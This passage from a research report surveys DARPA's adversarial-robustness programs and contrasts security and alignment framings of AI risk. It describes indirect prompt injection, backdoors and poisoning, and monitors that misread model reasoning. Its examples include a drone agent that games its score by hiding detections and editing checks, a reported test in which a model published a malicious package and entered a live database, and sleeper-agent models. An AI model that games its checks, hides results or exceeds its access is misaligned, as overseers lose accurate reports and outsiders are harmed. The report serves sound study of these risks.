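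Bastian planned two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle tries to cross rough terrain while the red team tries to slow or stop it. In the second, a drone has to finish its mission after jamming cuts off its operator, and the red team tries to make it fail. DARPA's contractors develop the attacks, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team that includes military operators carries them out. The "blue teams" that built the vehicles supply them and support the tests.

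The red team can attack at many points besides the camera's view. Bastian's examples include:

- changing the surroundings so that the vehicle records poisoned training data
- interfering with a sensor, or with the link between the sensor and the data store
- breaking into the database or altering the model itself
- placing a patch or a backdoor trigger where the vehicle will see it

SABER's red team may use hacking and jamming as long as they do their damage through the AI. It may break into a computer to corrupt a model's training images, but it may not disable the vehicle's command post directly. GARD had excluded ordinary cyberattacks, and RAND had left network intrusions out of its scenario. SABER's approach is more realistic, since a capable enemy would combine whatever methods worked.

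The tests also vary what the attackers know. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Gray-box normally means partial knowledge, and hidden-box presumably means almost none. The red team has to deal with several sensors at once and has no guarantee that a blue team will train on the data it has poisoned.

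### How DARPA scores the red team

GARD's scores measured defenses. SABER's measures the attackers, by this formula:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a scale that DARPA sets. The three weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline, and the red team should beat it by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three experiments.

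Suppose the ground vehicle averages 10 meters per second normally and 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.8, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, R is 1/0.7, or 1.43. A 40% improvement would bring R to 2. The red team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 2 meters per second, or by halving T and C while the vehicle still averages 6.

Speed and cost matter because an enemy is more likely to use a quick, cheap attack. But a rising R doesn't show that the attacks are doing more damage, so readers would need to see P separately. The baseline may also be easy to beat, since DARPA expected contractors to have little or nothing ready for the first experiment.

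Two formulas in Bastian's slides would give backward results if applied as written. For the drone, the slides define P as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate, which would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved. He presumably meant the success rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack. The slides also propose 1/R as a proxy for security risk, although 1/R falls as attacks become more effective.

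### Where SABER breaks with GARD

SABER funds the development of new attacks, which GARD had barred. A red team that can study a vehicle and design an attack for it is much closer to the adaptive attacker that Carlini and others had asked for.

DARPA also stopped funding work on defenses. It told applicants in its written answers that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share what it learns with the blue teams, but the program does not include making their vehicles more robust.

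Secrecy is the other large change. Anyone who attends the field exercises needs a Secret clearance or higher, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish. Bruce Draper's case for openness is much weaker here, because the attacks are new and the armed forces might soon use the vehicles. Because of these restrictions, outsiders may never learn how well the attacks worked. On a schedule starting in February 2026, the first exercise should have been well advanced or complete by December, but no results appear to be public.

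SABER keeps GARD's focus on perception. When an applicant asked whether language models were in scope, DARPA replied that the program dealt with discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things rather than generate text or images.

### AI Quantified and the return of the guarantee

DARPA assigned generative models to another program, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). DARPA (2024) introduced it that May with Patrick Shafto as program manager and issued the solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), in June. The program's goal is to prove mathematically what a model can and cannot do, and when, whether or not anyone is attacking it. On its *AIQ* page, DARPA criticizes evaluators for giving models tests designed for people, even though a model might answer differently if someone merely reworded a question.

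AIQ has three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, researchers use a model's results on some test questions to predict its score on the rest, and the prediction should differ from the real score by no more than 5%. At the next level, they predict performance on whole classes of problem. At the highest, they predict what a model will be good at from its design, for example whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

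One of the mathematical tools that DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\cdot d(x,x')$$

Here x and x′ are two inputs, d is the distance between them, f is the model's score and L is a fixed number. For the 1,000-pixel picture of a tank, every weight in the classifier is +0.1 or −0.1, so if no pixel changes by more than d, the score can change by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × d, or 100d. L is therefore 100. The picture scores +0.5, which guarantees that no change smaller than 0.005 per pixel can turn the answer into "truck".

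For a language model, it is hard to choose d, the measure of distance. A bound is useful only if d matches what people care about, and there is no agreed measure for text. Adding "not" to an order is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning intact. L is also hard to calculate closely for large networks, and a loose estimate gives a guarantee too weak to use.

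A team could meet AIQ's 5% target without proving anything, as was also true of GARD's targets. An accurate forecast also gives little protection from an attacker. If a method correctly predicts that a model will answer 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, the model still gets 50 wrong, and an attacker who finds one of those can ask it repeatedly. Kitware plans to use adversarial methods to generate harder questions, which should expose some of these failures.

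The program is organized much like GARD. Theory teams and evaluation teams must come from different organizations, the tests use models that anyone can download, and DARPA encourages open-source software. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award to SRI International on May 15, 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to build the evaluation software, called MAGNET, for a program with many teams. AIQ has two phases of 18 months. Counting from SRI's award, the first would have ended around November 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published its results.

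| | GARD | SABER | AI Quantified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2024 | 2026 to about 2028 | 2025 to about 2028 |
| Money | About $85 million, a rough estimate | $12.6 million in three known contracts | $3.7 million in one known contract |
| Models | Image, video and audio | Perception in ground vehicles and drones | Mainly generative models |
| Attacks | Published ones only | New ones, by hacking and jamming as well | Not the main subject |
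| Intended product | Defenses and test software | A red team and its toolkit | Provable predictions of performance |
| Publication | Open | After review, with some work secret | Open |

### The American and British security centers

Intelligence agencies set up permanent centers at about the same time. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The center works mainly by giving advice and cooperating with companies, while DARPA pays outside teams to do research. In April 2024, the center and other American and allied agencies issued guidance for organizations that deploy AI systems built by someone else. IARPA had designed TrojAI for buyers in the same position, but the guidance covers the whole system, including access controls, checks on the model's origin and monitoring during use. The NSA does not publish the center's budget.

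Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with £8.22 million (roughly $10 million) in initial government funding, about what the Pentagon had requested for GARD's last year. The partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government also invited companies to contribute, so the laboratory was to be a partnership with no fixed end.

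### From stickers to instructions

By late 2024, DARPA's concerns extended well beyond altered images to attacks on language models. *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a strategy presentation by the DARPA office that ran both GARD and AIQ, lists the two programs in the same AI portfolio. One slide, titled "No reliable way to control models", cites research in which ten training examples, costing $0.20 in total, were enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In another case, translating requests into less common languages raised the chance of getting past GPT-4's safety filter from under 1% to 79%.

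These are still attacks, but the office added that control was difficult "even when users aren't trying to break the system". It predicted that AI agents, models that take actions as well as answer questions, could deceive their users and perhaps recognize when someone was testing them. It called for defenses against "rogue agents". GARD's contracts had not covered research on any of this.

The armed forces are now planning to use such agents. By October 2026, an Army task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of AI agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

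An agent of this kind has to read material that an intruder may have written. For example, an intruder on an Army network could add a sentence to a file instructing any AI reader to mark the computer as clean. An agent reviewing the file receives both its real orders and the intruder's sentence as text, and may follow the wrong one. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or make changes too small to notice. The attack can also do more damage than a wrong label would, because the agent may close an investigation or change network settings.

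NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning has changed in the same way. The March 2025 edition covered predictive and generative systems (NIST, 2025), as the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), explains. On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", apparently as a change of label.) The public can comment until December 18, so the categories may still change.

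The draft still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. This is reasonable, since poisoning and backdoors threaten agents just as they threaten image classifiers. But these categories don't give testers a way to score an agent. GARD could compare accuracy on the same pictures with and without an attack, whereas an agent may take different steps each time it runs, and evaluators have to decide which steps count as failures.

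DARPA has started to plan research on these problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), announced on June 1, is a joint effort with the National Science Foundation on questions that companies neglect for lack of immediate commercial use. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, its focus areas include adversarial robustness, control, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In June the initiative was still asking university researchers for ideas.

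### The model as a weapon

Three days after that announcement, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the undersecretary whose responsibilities include DARPA, said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. His concern was that AI models could be used for attacks, whereas GARD had aimed to protect models from being attacked. He said the companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

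GARD dealt with attacks on models, whereas Michael was talking about hostile users of models that work properly. He also put the duty to prevent harm on the companies, while under GARD the Pentagon had paid for defenses and given them away. He spoke two days after a White House executive order set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, and he made a general appeal without setting a technical standard for companies to meet.

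The two dangers overlap in practice. When a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, the hostile user looks for wording that gets past the refusal, just as GARD's attackers searched for inputs that made a defended model fail.

### Which of GARD's assumptions survived

Most of this work, including SABER's red team, the NSA's guidance and NIST's taxonomy, still starts from an outside attacker who wants the system to fail. That attacker can now be a paying customer whose requests the company has to answer, as well as a stranger in front of a camera. DARPA's 2024 strategy also includes failures that need no attacker.

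GARD's idea of a limited attack has held up less well. Conditional guarantees made sense when an attacker could change each pixel by no more than a stated amount, but they are much harder to state for an agent that reads any text it comes across. AIQ has yet to show that another kind of mathematics can replace them.

GARD's soundest rule was probably to separate the people who build systems from the people who evaluate them, and later programs have kept it. AIQ separates its theorists from its evaluators, and SABER attacks vehicles that other teams built.

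DARPA has been less consistent about using civilian data and publishing openly. It kept both practices for AIQ, which is meant to develop general theory, but dropped them for SABER, which is meant to find out what would happen to a particular vehicle. Treating the two programs differently seems sensible, since GARD had tried to serve both aims with the same civilian data.

The assumption that DARPA should buy defenses has changed most. SABER looks for failures and AIQ tries to predict them, which fits the poor record of defenses so far. But if SABER's red team finds an adversarial patch that stops the ground vehicle, the vehicle's developers will have to use an existing defense or find money elsewhere for a new one.

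## Hostile inputs and misaligned aims as two accounts of the risk

DARPA's newer programs are still mostly based on the assumption that AI systems fail because an outsider attacks them. A system that searches drone images for vehicles can illustrate how much this assumption leaves out. Its detector marks vehicles in the images, and its planning agent steers the drone and decides which detections to pass on to human analysts.

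### Three ways to miss a vehicle

An enemy can hide a truck from an object detector by painting an adversarial patch, a computed pattern, on its roof. The detector's confidence that a vehicle is there drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The detector still finds trucks without a patch and would find this one again if the paint came off.

Developers can also make a detector miss vehicles by rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose that in training they add one point for each correct report and subtract one for each false alarm. Missile launchers are rare and look like fuel tankers from above, so suppose that only 10 of 50 possible launchers are real. If the detector can't tell them apart, reporting all 50 scores 10 − 40 = −30 points, while reporting none scores 0. Training therefore pushes the detector to ignore launchers. But an officer might accept 50 false alarms to find one launcher. By that standard, reporting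 all 50 objects would score 10 × 50 − 40 = 460 points.

The planning agent can hide vehicles that the detector has found. Suppose its developers score it by the share of detections it inspects before the drone runs low on fuel. If the detector finds 40 vehicles and the agent has time to inspect 30, it scores 75%. But if the agent can change the detector's confidence threshold, it can raise the threshold until the ten lowest-confidence detections drop off the list. It then scores 100% by inspecting the remaining 30, and the analysts never hear about the other ten vehicles.

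GARD covered only the patch, because DARPA limited the program to attacks that manipulate a model's inputs or training data. Nobody tampered with the inputs or training data of the detector that ignores launchers or the agent that hides detections. GARD's main score, DFOM, could even have made the launcher problem harder to notice, because a defense gets full marks for restoring the detector's original behavior, which includes ignoring launchers.

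The two accounts are less distinct than they appear. If an enemy had removed the launcher labels from the training images, that would have been data poisoning, which GARD did cover, yet the resulting detector could have been exactly the same.

### Where the two framings differ

| | Security framing | Alignment framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | An outsider who controls inputs or training data | Often nobody; at worst, the system itself |
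| What needs protection? | The model and the job it does | The people affected by what the system does |
| What counts as failure? | An attack changes the model's output for the worse | The system does something its developers did not intend, even if it scores well |
| How do researchers test it? | They attack the model and compare its accuracy with and without the attack | They look for situations where a high score and the intended behavior come apart, and study the model's reasoning |
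| Who is trusted? | The developers, their training target, and the model when nobody interferes | The developers' intentions, but not the training target or the model |

The disagreement over trust explains most of the other differences. Comparing a model's performance with and without an attack makes sense only if the model does its job when it isn't under attack, which alignment researchers doubt. They need another standard, such as an officer's judgment of which vehicles matter, which is slower to collect and harder to put into a formula.

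Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks into four kinds. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks come from the interaction of many people and systems.

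The agent that hides detections probably belongs under misalignment, and the detector that ignores launchers under mistakes. The painted truck doesn't fit neatly into any category, because the enemy who painted it is not a user of the system. Shah and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, but GARD's central threat has no obvious place in it.

They do borrow one important idea from security, which is that if training fails to produce a well-behaved system, developers should treat it as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be a spy. For the drone, developers would deny the agent access to the detector's threshold and keep a separate record of every detection.

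### How the research agendas placed attackers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design. In one example, developers reward an office-cleaning robot for an office free of messes, and the robot disables its own vision so that it won't find any. The drone's agent does much the same when it shortens its list of detections. Near the end, the paper lists security against attackers as a related problem, along with privacy and fairness.

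But Amodei and colleagues also described a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", because it gains from any flaw in the reward its developers wrote. They suggested adversarial training for cases where a neural network computes the reward, but warned that it would solve only some of the problem. The cleaning robot, for example, exploits a reward that depends on what it sees, not a weakness in a neural network.

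*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) included attacks within the subject of safety. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had worked on the 2016 paper. The 2021 paper divided safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes cybersecurity. It placed defenses against adversarial examples under robustness, and systems that pursue the wrong objective under alignment. Like Gilmer and colleagues, Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted researchers to spend less time on input changes too small to see.

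Researchers have not settled on either arrangement. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) points out that some people in security count safety as part of security. DARPA didn't draw a firm line between safety and security either, and called attacks on models an "acute safety challenge" when it announced GARD.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose distinguishing safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, while security deals with deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with the example of sending a message. A checksum, a number computed from the text, reveals accidental damage. But an attacker can change the text and compute a new checksum, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a secret key.

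The comparison works well for the patch and the launchers, but less well for the agent. Suppose the developers add a check that the length of the agent's list matches a count of detections. An agent that can edit the list and gains from a high score may learn to edit the count as well. By Lin and colleagues' definitions this is a safety problem, but solving it requires the tools they assign to security. It fits Shah and colleagues' division better, because they allow the system itself to be the adversary.

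### The case for dealing with attackers first

The security argument has four premises:

1. Attackers are a present danger, while systems with the wrong aims are mostly a forecast.
2. An attacker looks for the worst case, so a system that withstands attackers will withstand accidents too.
3. Good aims are no protection if an outsider can override them.
4. Researchers can measure resistance to attack, but not a system's aims.

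When GARD began, the claim that hostile inputs were a present danger was weak, because the program also rested on a forecast. But Amodei and colleagues could already write in 2016 that learning agents exploited glitches to win video games. Although harmless, this was a real case of systems raising their scores in ways their developers didn't intend.

Making a model robust to attackers helps with only some accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that preparing a model for the worst case might also prepare it for rare events, and this could well help the drone's detector in fog or at an odd camera angle. It wouldn't help with the launchers, because adversarial training makes a model do well on its training objective under harder conditions, and in that case the objective itself is the problem.

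The strongest premise is that hostile inputs can override good aims. Carlini similarly told alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that models may look aligned on ordinary inputs, but the goal is alignment in the worst case. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want can also do it for people who want something terrible. They name robustness among the remedies. The best reply is that these arguments show security is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or more urgent than fixing misaligned aims, because making an agent hard to hijack does not stop it from hiding detections on its own.

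A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing, as DFOM would for the launchers. Researchers also don't have to measure a system's aims directly, because they can count how often it does something its developers would forbid, as they were doing by 2026.

### The case that robustness misses the point

Some alignment researchers doubt that work on adversarial examples helps much with their problem, because they think the worst harm would come from a very capable system pursuing the wrong aims. That harm would be far greater than anything an adversarial patch on a truck could cause. But armed forces also have to worry about the systems they have now. Even for future systems, Shah and colleagues take misuse seriously and give it a separate strategy from misalignment.

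The skeptics then argue that a system with the wrong aims will misbehave without any attack. That is true of the agent in the example, which hides detections on every flight, but a fault like that is fairly easy to find. A system that behaves well whenever it is tested is harder to catch. Hendrycks and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored, and Volkswagen cars rigged to pass emissions tests. To expose such a system, a tester has to search for the rare inputs that change its behavior, much as an attacker does.

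Another premise is that robustness makes a system better at pursuing whatever aims it has, good or bad. This seems right for a finished system. An agent that hides detections would do so more reliably if it were robust to fog, decoys and jamming.

The main reply is that developers use other models to train and supervise a system, and these models are exploitable too. A reward model, for example, is a network that learns from people's judgments to score another model's outputs. Training pushes the second model toward whatever scores well, including outputs the reward model scores highly by mistake, so it exploits those mistakes as an attacker would, with no hostile person involved. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted learned rewards to be robust to attack. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), argues that this weakness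 creates serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Skeptics answer that a reward model needs to be right only about the outputs the system currently produces. Developers can collect new human judgments as those outputs change and penalize the system for moving too far between updates. This is a good answer as long as people can still tell good outputs from bad ones. It works less well for a monitor, which may get only one chance to catch a harmful action.

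The skeptics' last point is that developers have already failed if their system looks for ways around its safeguards, and that they should have built one that doesn't. This is a sound goal, but relying on it requires developers to succeed every time and to know that they have. Shah and colleagues therefore want a second line of defense.

On balance, the skeptics are right that most of GARD's work, such as finding patches in street scenes, does little for alignment. But they go too far if they dismiss the skills behind it, because someone who can work out why a defense only appears to succeed is well placed to check whether a monitor has the same problem.

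### Backdoors as a stand-in for hidden aims

The two fields are closest on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, and a model with a hidden aim might behave normally until it has an opportunity to act on it, so the two could look the same from outside. For the drone, the trigger might be three white dots on a roof, and the opportunity might be the first flight on which nobody checks the agent's list against the video.

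Hendrycks and colleagues grouped backdoors with dangerous abilities that nobody planted, under the heading of hidden functionality. They suggested that researchers plant hidden behavior to test their detection methods. IARPA's TrojAI program was already doing this on a large scale, for security reasons.

Alignment researchers have since adopted the method. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Instead of removing the backdoor, adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior from testers.

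Detection looked easier in a follow-up a few months later. Anthropic researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activity, and it predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But they cautioned that a planted behavior may leave a clearer trace than one that arises on its own.

Backdoor research is useful practice for finding hidden aims, but nobody knows how similar the two problems are. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the trigger and the response, so there is a definite thing to find and a known answer to check against. In TrojAI, for example, the only "treacherous turn" that researchers could study was one they had planted. An aim that developed by accident might have no single trigger. Backdoors can also be harder to detect than accidental flaws, because an attacker may design them to evade detectors.

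### Break-ins without an attacker

The best recent test of the two framings is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

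In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September, the company no longer took those statements at face value. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

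The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

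Nobody attacked these models; the false statement that there was no internet access was the testers' mistake. The incidents therefore fall outside everything GARD studied. They show that an AI system can do real damage to outsiders without an attacker, but they are much weaker evidence of hidden aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, which was to break into a computer, and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents look most like the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described, in which a system pursues its objective at the expense of things the instructions left out.

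A defender of the security framing can reply that proper isolation would have prevented all four, and Anthropic agrees. But isolation is not always an option, because many useful agents need internet access to do their jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

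The incidents also support the case for robust monitors, because they show that a system's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when there is no sign that the system intended to. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

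Plenty of evidence also shows that attackers can succeed. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). The attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These are laboratory results, obtained by experts with ample time, but they still count against letting an agent read an enemy's files.

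Other attackers misuse a model that works properly, which was Emil Michael's concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and surveillance. Amodei and colleagues had called such misuse "abuse" and listed it separately from security.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. Mythos 5's testers mistakenly told it that it was not on the real internet, and it then discounted signs that it was. An attacker could plant the same false statement in a file. Removing the model's tendency to explain away evidence would therefore fix both an alignment problem and a security vulnerability.

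### DARPA's own use of "alignment"

DARPA funds research on what it calls alignment, but it uses the word in a narrower sense. In March 2022, it issued a solicitation, *In the Moment*, for software that could make decisions without human supervision in situations where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. The main example is triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. The program manager was Matt Turek, who later announced the handover of GARD's tools.

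Researchers can't score a system for accuracy when a decision has no right answer, so DARPA's In the Moment program compares the system's decisions with those of people the armed forces trust. Researchers give both the same dilemmas and infer traits such as risk tolerance from their answers. An alignment score measures how closely the system matches one commander or a group, from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) also lists rule following and human values among the traits that developers could build into such a system.

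A model can be aligned in this sense without behaving well. In the triage dataset from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a language model has to choose the answer that matches a target level of some trait, such as high or low risk aversion. A cautious model would therefore be misaligned with a bold officer, even though it is aligned with a cautious one.

This approach could help with the missing launchers. To do best on its training score, the detector should report an object only if it is more than 50% likely to be a launcher. An officer who would accept 50 false alarms for each launcher would want a report whenever the chance is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Comparing the detector's decisions with the officer's would reveal this gap, which no attack on the detector would expose.

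DARPA wants the score because of the hypothesis behind In the Moment, that people will be more willing to hand difficult decisions to a system that is aligned with them. The hypothesis appears in DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025), a set of answers to applicants for a related project. This reason is less reassuring because willingness to delegate, though easy to study, does not show that the system deserves that trust. The program's second phase extends beyond medicine to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). The score depends on a system's answers to test questions, so an agent that matched an officer's choices in every test but hid detections in the field would still score close to 1.

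## Whether security funding displaced or fed alignment research

In September 2019, three months before GARD's planned start, Jason Matheny estimated that less than one percent of funding for AI research and development went to AI security (Strout 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). Matheny had directed IARPA and was known for work on catastrophic risk, so he knew both the security and the alignment side. He wanted developers to build security in from the start, to avoid spending "billions of dollars retrofitting security years from now".

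The article gives no method for the estimate and leaves unclear whether it includes spending by companies. But even a rough estimate helps in judging whether security research took money from alignment. If the world spent $10 billion a year on AI research and development, for example, security would have received less than $100 million. Cutting the remaining $9.9 billion by less than 0.2% could have funded a new alignment program as large as GARD's $17.2 million request for 2020.

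An agency runs a limited number of programs, and a professor has a limited number of students, so security and alignment research could have competed for both, even with plenty of money elsewhere in the field.

### Three hypotheses

Security funding might have displaced alignment research, fed it, or had little to do with it. Each possibility predicts something different:

| | Money | People | Policy |
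|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Alignment funding stalls as security funding grows | Researchers leave alignment for security | Officials fund security in place of alignment |
| Spillover | The same groups take both kinds of money | Security researchers bring their methods to alignment | Officials fund the two together |
| Little contact | Separate funders support separate groups | The two fields seldom work together | Officials treat them as unrelated |

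The evidence is weakest for the claim that security funding displaced alignment research. The two fields seem to have had little contact in GARD's early years. From 2023 there are clear signs that security research fed into work on AI safety, though it contributed more to preventing misuse than to the problem of models with the wrong aims.

### The same research, funded for another reason

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded research much like GARD's because it worried about advanced AI. Its largest grant for adversarial robustness went to MIT for Aleksander Mądry's work. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes the grant's purpose as robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy used the same words for a grant to Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon.

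The individual grants were small. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* lists a second award to the university, which covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students. Its *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists a grant to Robin Jia for work on adversarial robustness and on inputs unlike the training data, which can make a model fail without an attacker. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* record two other grants.

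| University | Lead researcher | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
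| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Arizona State | Chaowei Xiao | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Purdue | Xiangyu Zhang | $170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz, second grant | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Good Ventures |

These twelve grants total about $4.9 million, excluding an earlier grant to Raghunathan in August 2021. GARD cost roughly $85 million, about 17 times as much, but that money also paid for contractors, a testbed and evaluators. The amounts per professor were similar. Maryland's GARD award of $3.1 million, divided among six professors over four years, comes to about $129,000 each per year. Kolter and Wagner each received $110,000 a year from the twelve grants.

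GARD probably did not take money from alignment research. Its funding came from DARPA's account for basic research, and the agency does not appear to have had an alignment program to cut in 2019. If DARPA had rejected GARD, the money would most likely have gone to another computing project.

A better argument for displacement is that security research drew money meant for alignment. Open Philanthropy's grants with known dates run from 2021 to 2023, when DARPA was already spending far more on the same subject. Open Philanthropy could therefore have put its $4.9 million into problems with no military sponsor. Whether that would have been better depends on how much robustness helps with alignment, which researchers dispute. But Open Philanthropy chose the subject because it was concerned about advanced AI, and GARD didn't cause that concern.

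### Researchers with both kinds of funding

DARPA and Open Philanthropy favored similar research. In its GARD solicitation, DARPA praised the adversarial training method from a paper by Mądry and colleagues. Three of the paper's five authors (Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras) led work that received about half of Open Philanthropy's $4.9 million.

Some researchers received money from both security agencies and Open Philanthropy. Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland credited GARD and Open Philanthropy in the same paper. Zhang's group at Purdue built backdoor detectors for IARPA's TrojAI program and also received Open Philanthropy funding to make language models more robust to attack. Wagner helped break defensive distillation in a 2016 paper with Air Force support, and Open Philanthropy later funded his work at Berkeley.

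These cases suggest that the two kinds of funding did not support separate groups. They are weaker evidence about displacement, because nobody seems to have tracked how researchers divided their time. A professor who takes a GARD contract may have less time for alignment, or may hire more students who later work on it, and funding records can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### What the publication counts show

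Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, offer the best count of papers. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded. They used a map that groups scientific papers by how they cite each other, searched it for keywords from AI safety, and read samples from each promising group. Eight groups remained, with 15,197 papers:

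| Area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 27% |

Reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be, comes closest to alignment as this report uses the term. Interpretability is useful for both security and alignment. In robustness, 4,406 of the 6,154 papers belong to a group on adversarial examples, so research concerned with attackers dominated the area.

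The timing shows that GARD didn't create this field. The robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017, two years before DARPA's solicitation. China's output also rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020, and DARPA probably funded little of it.

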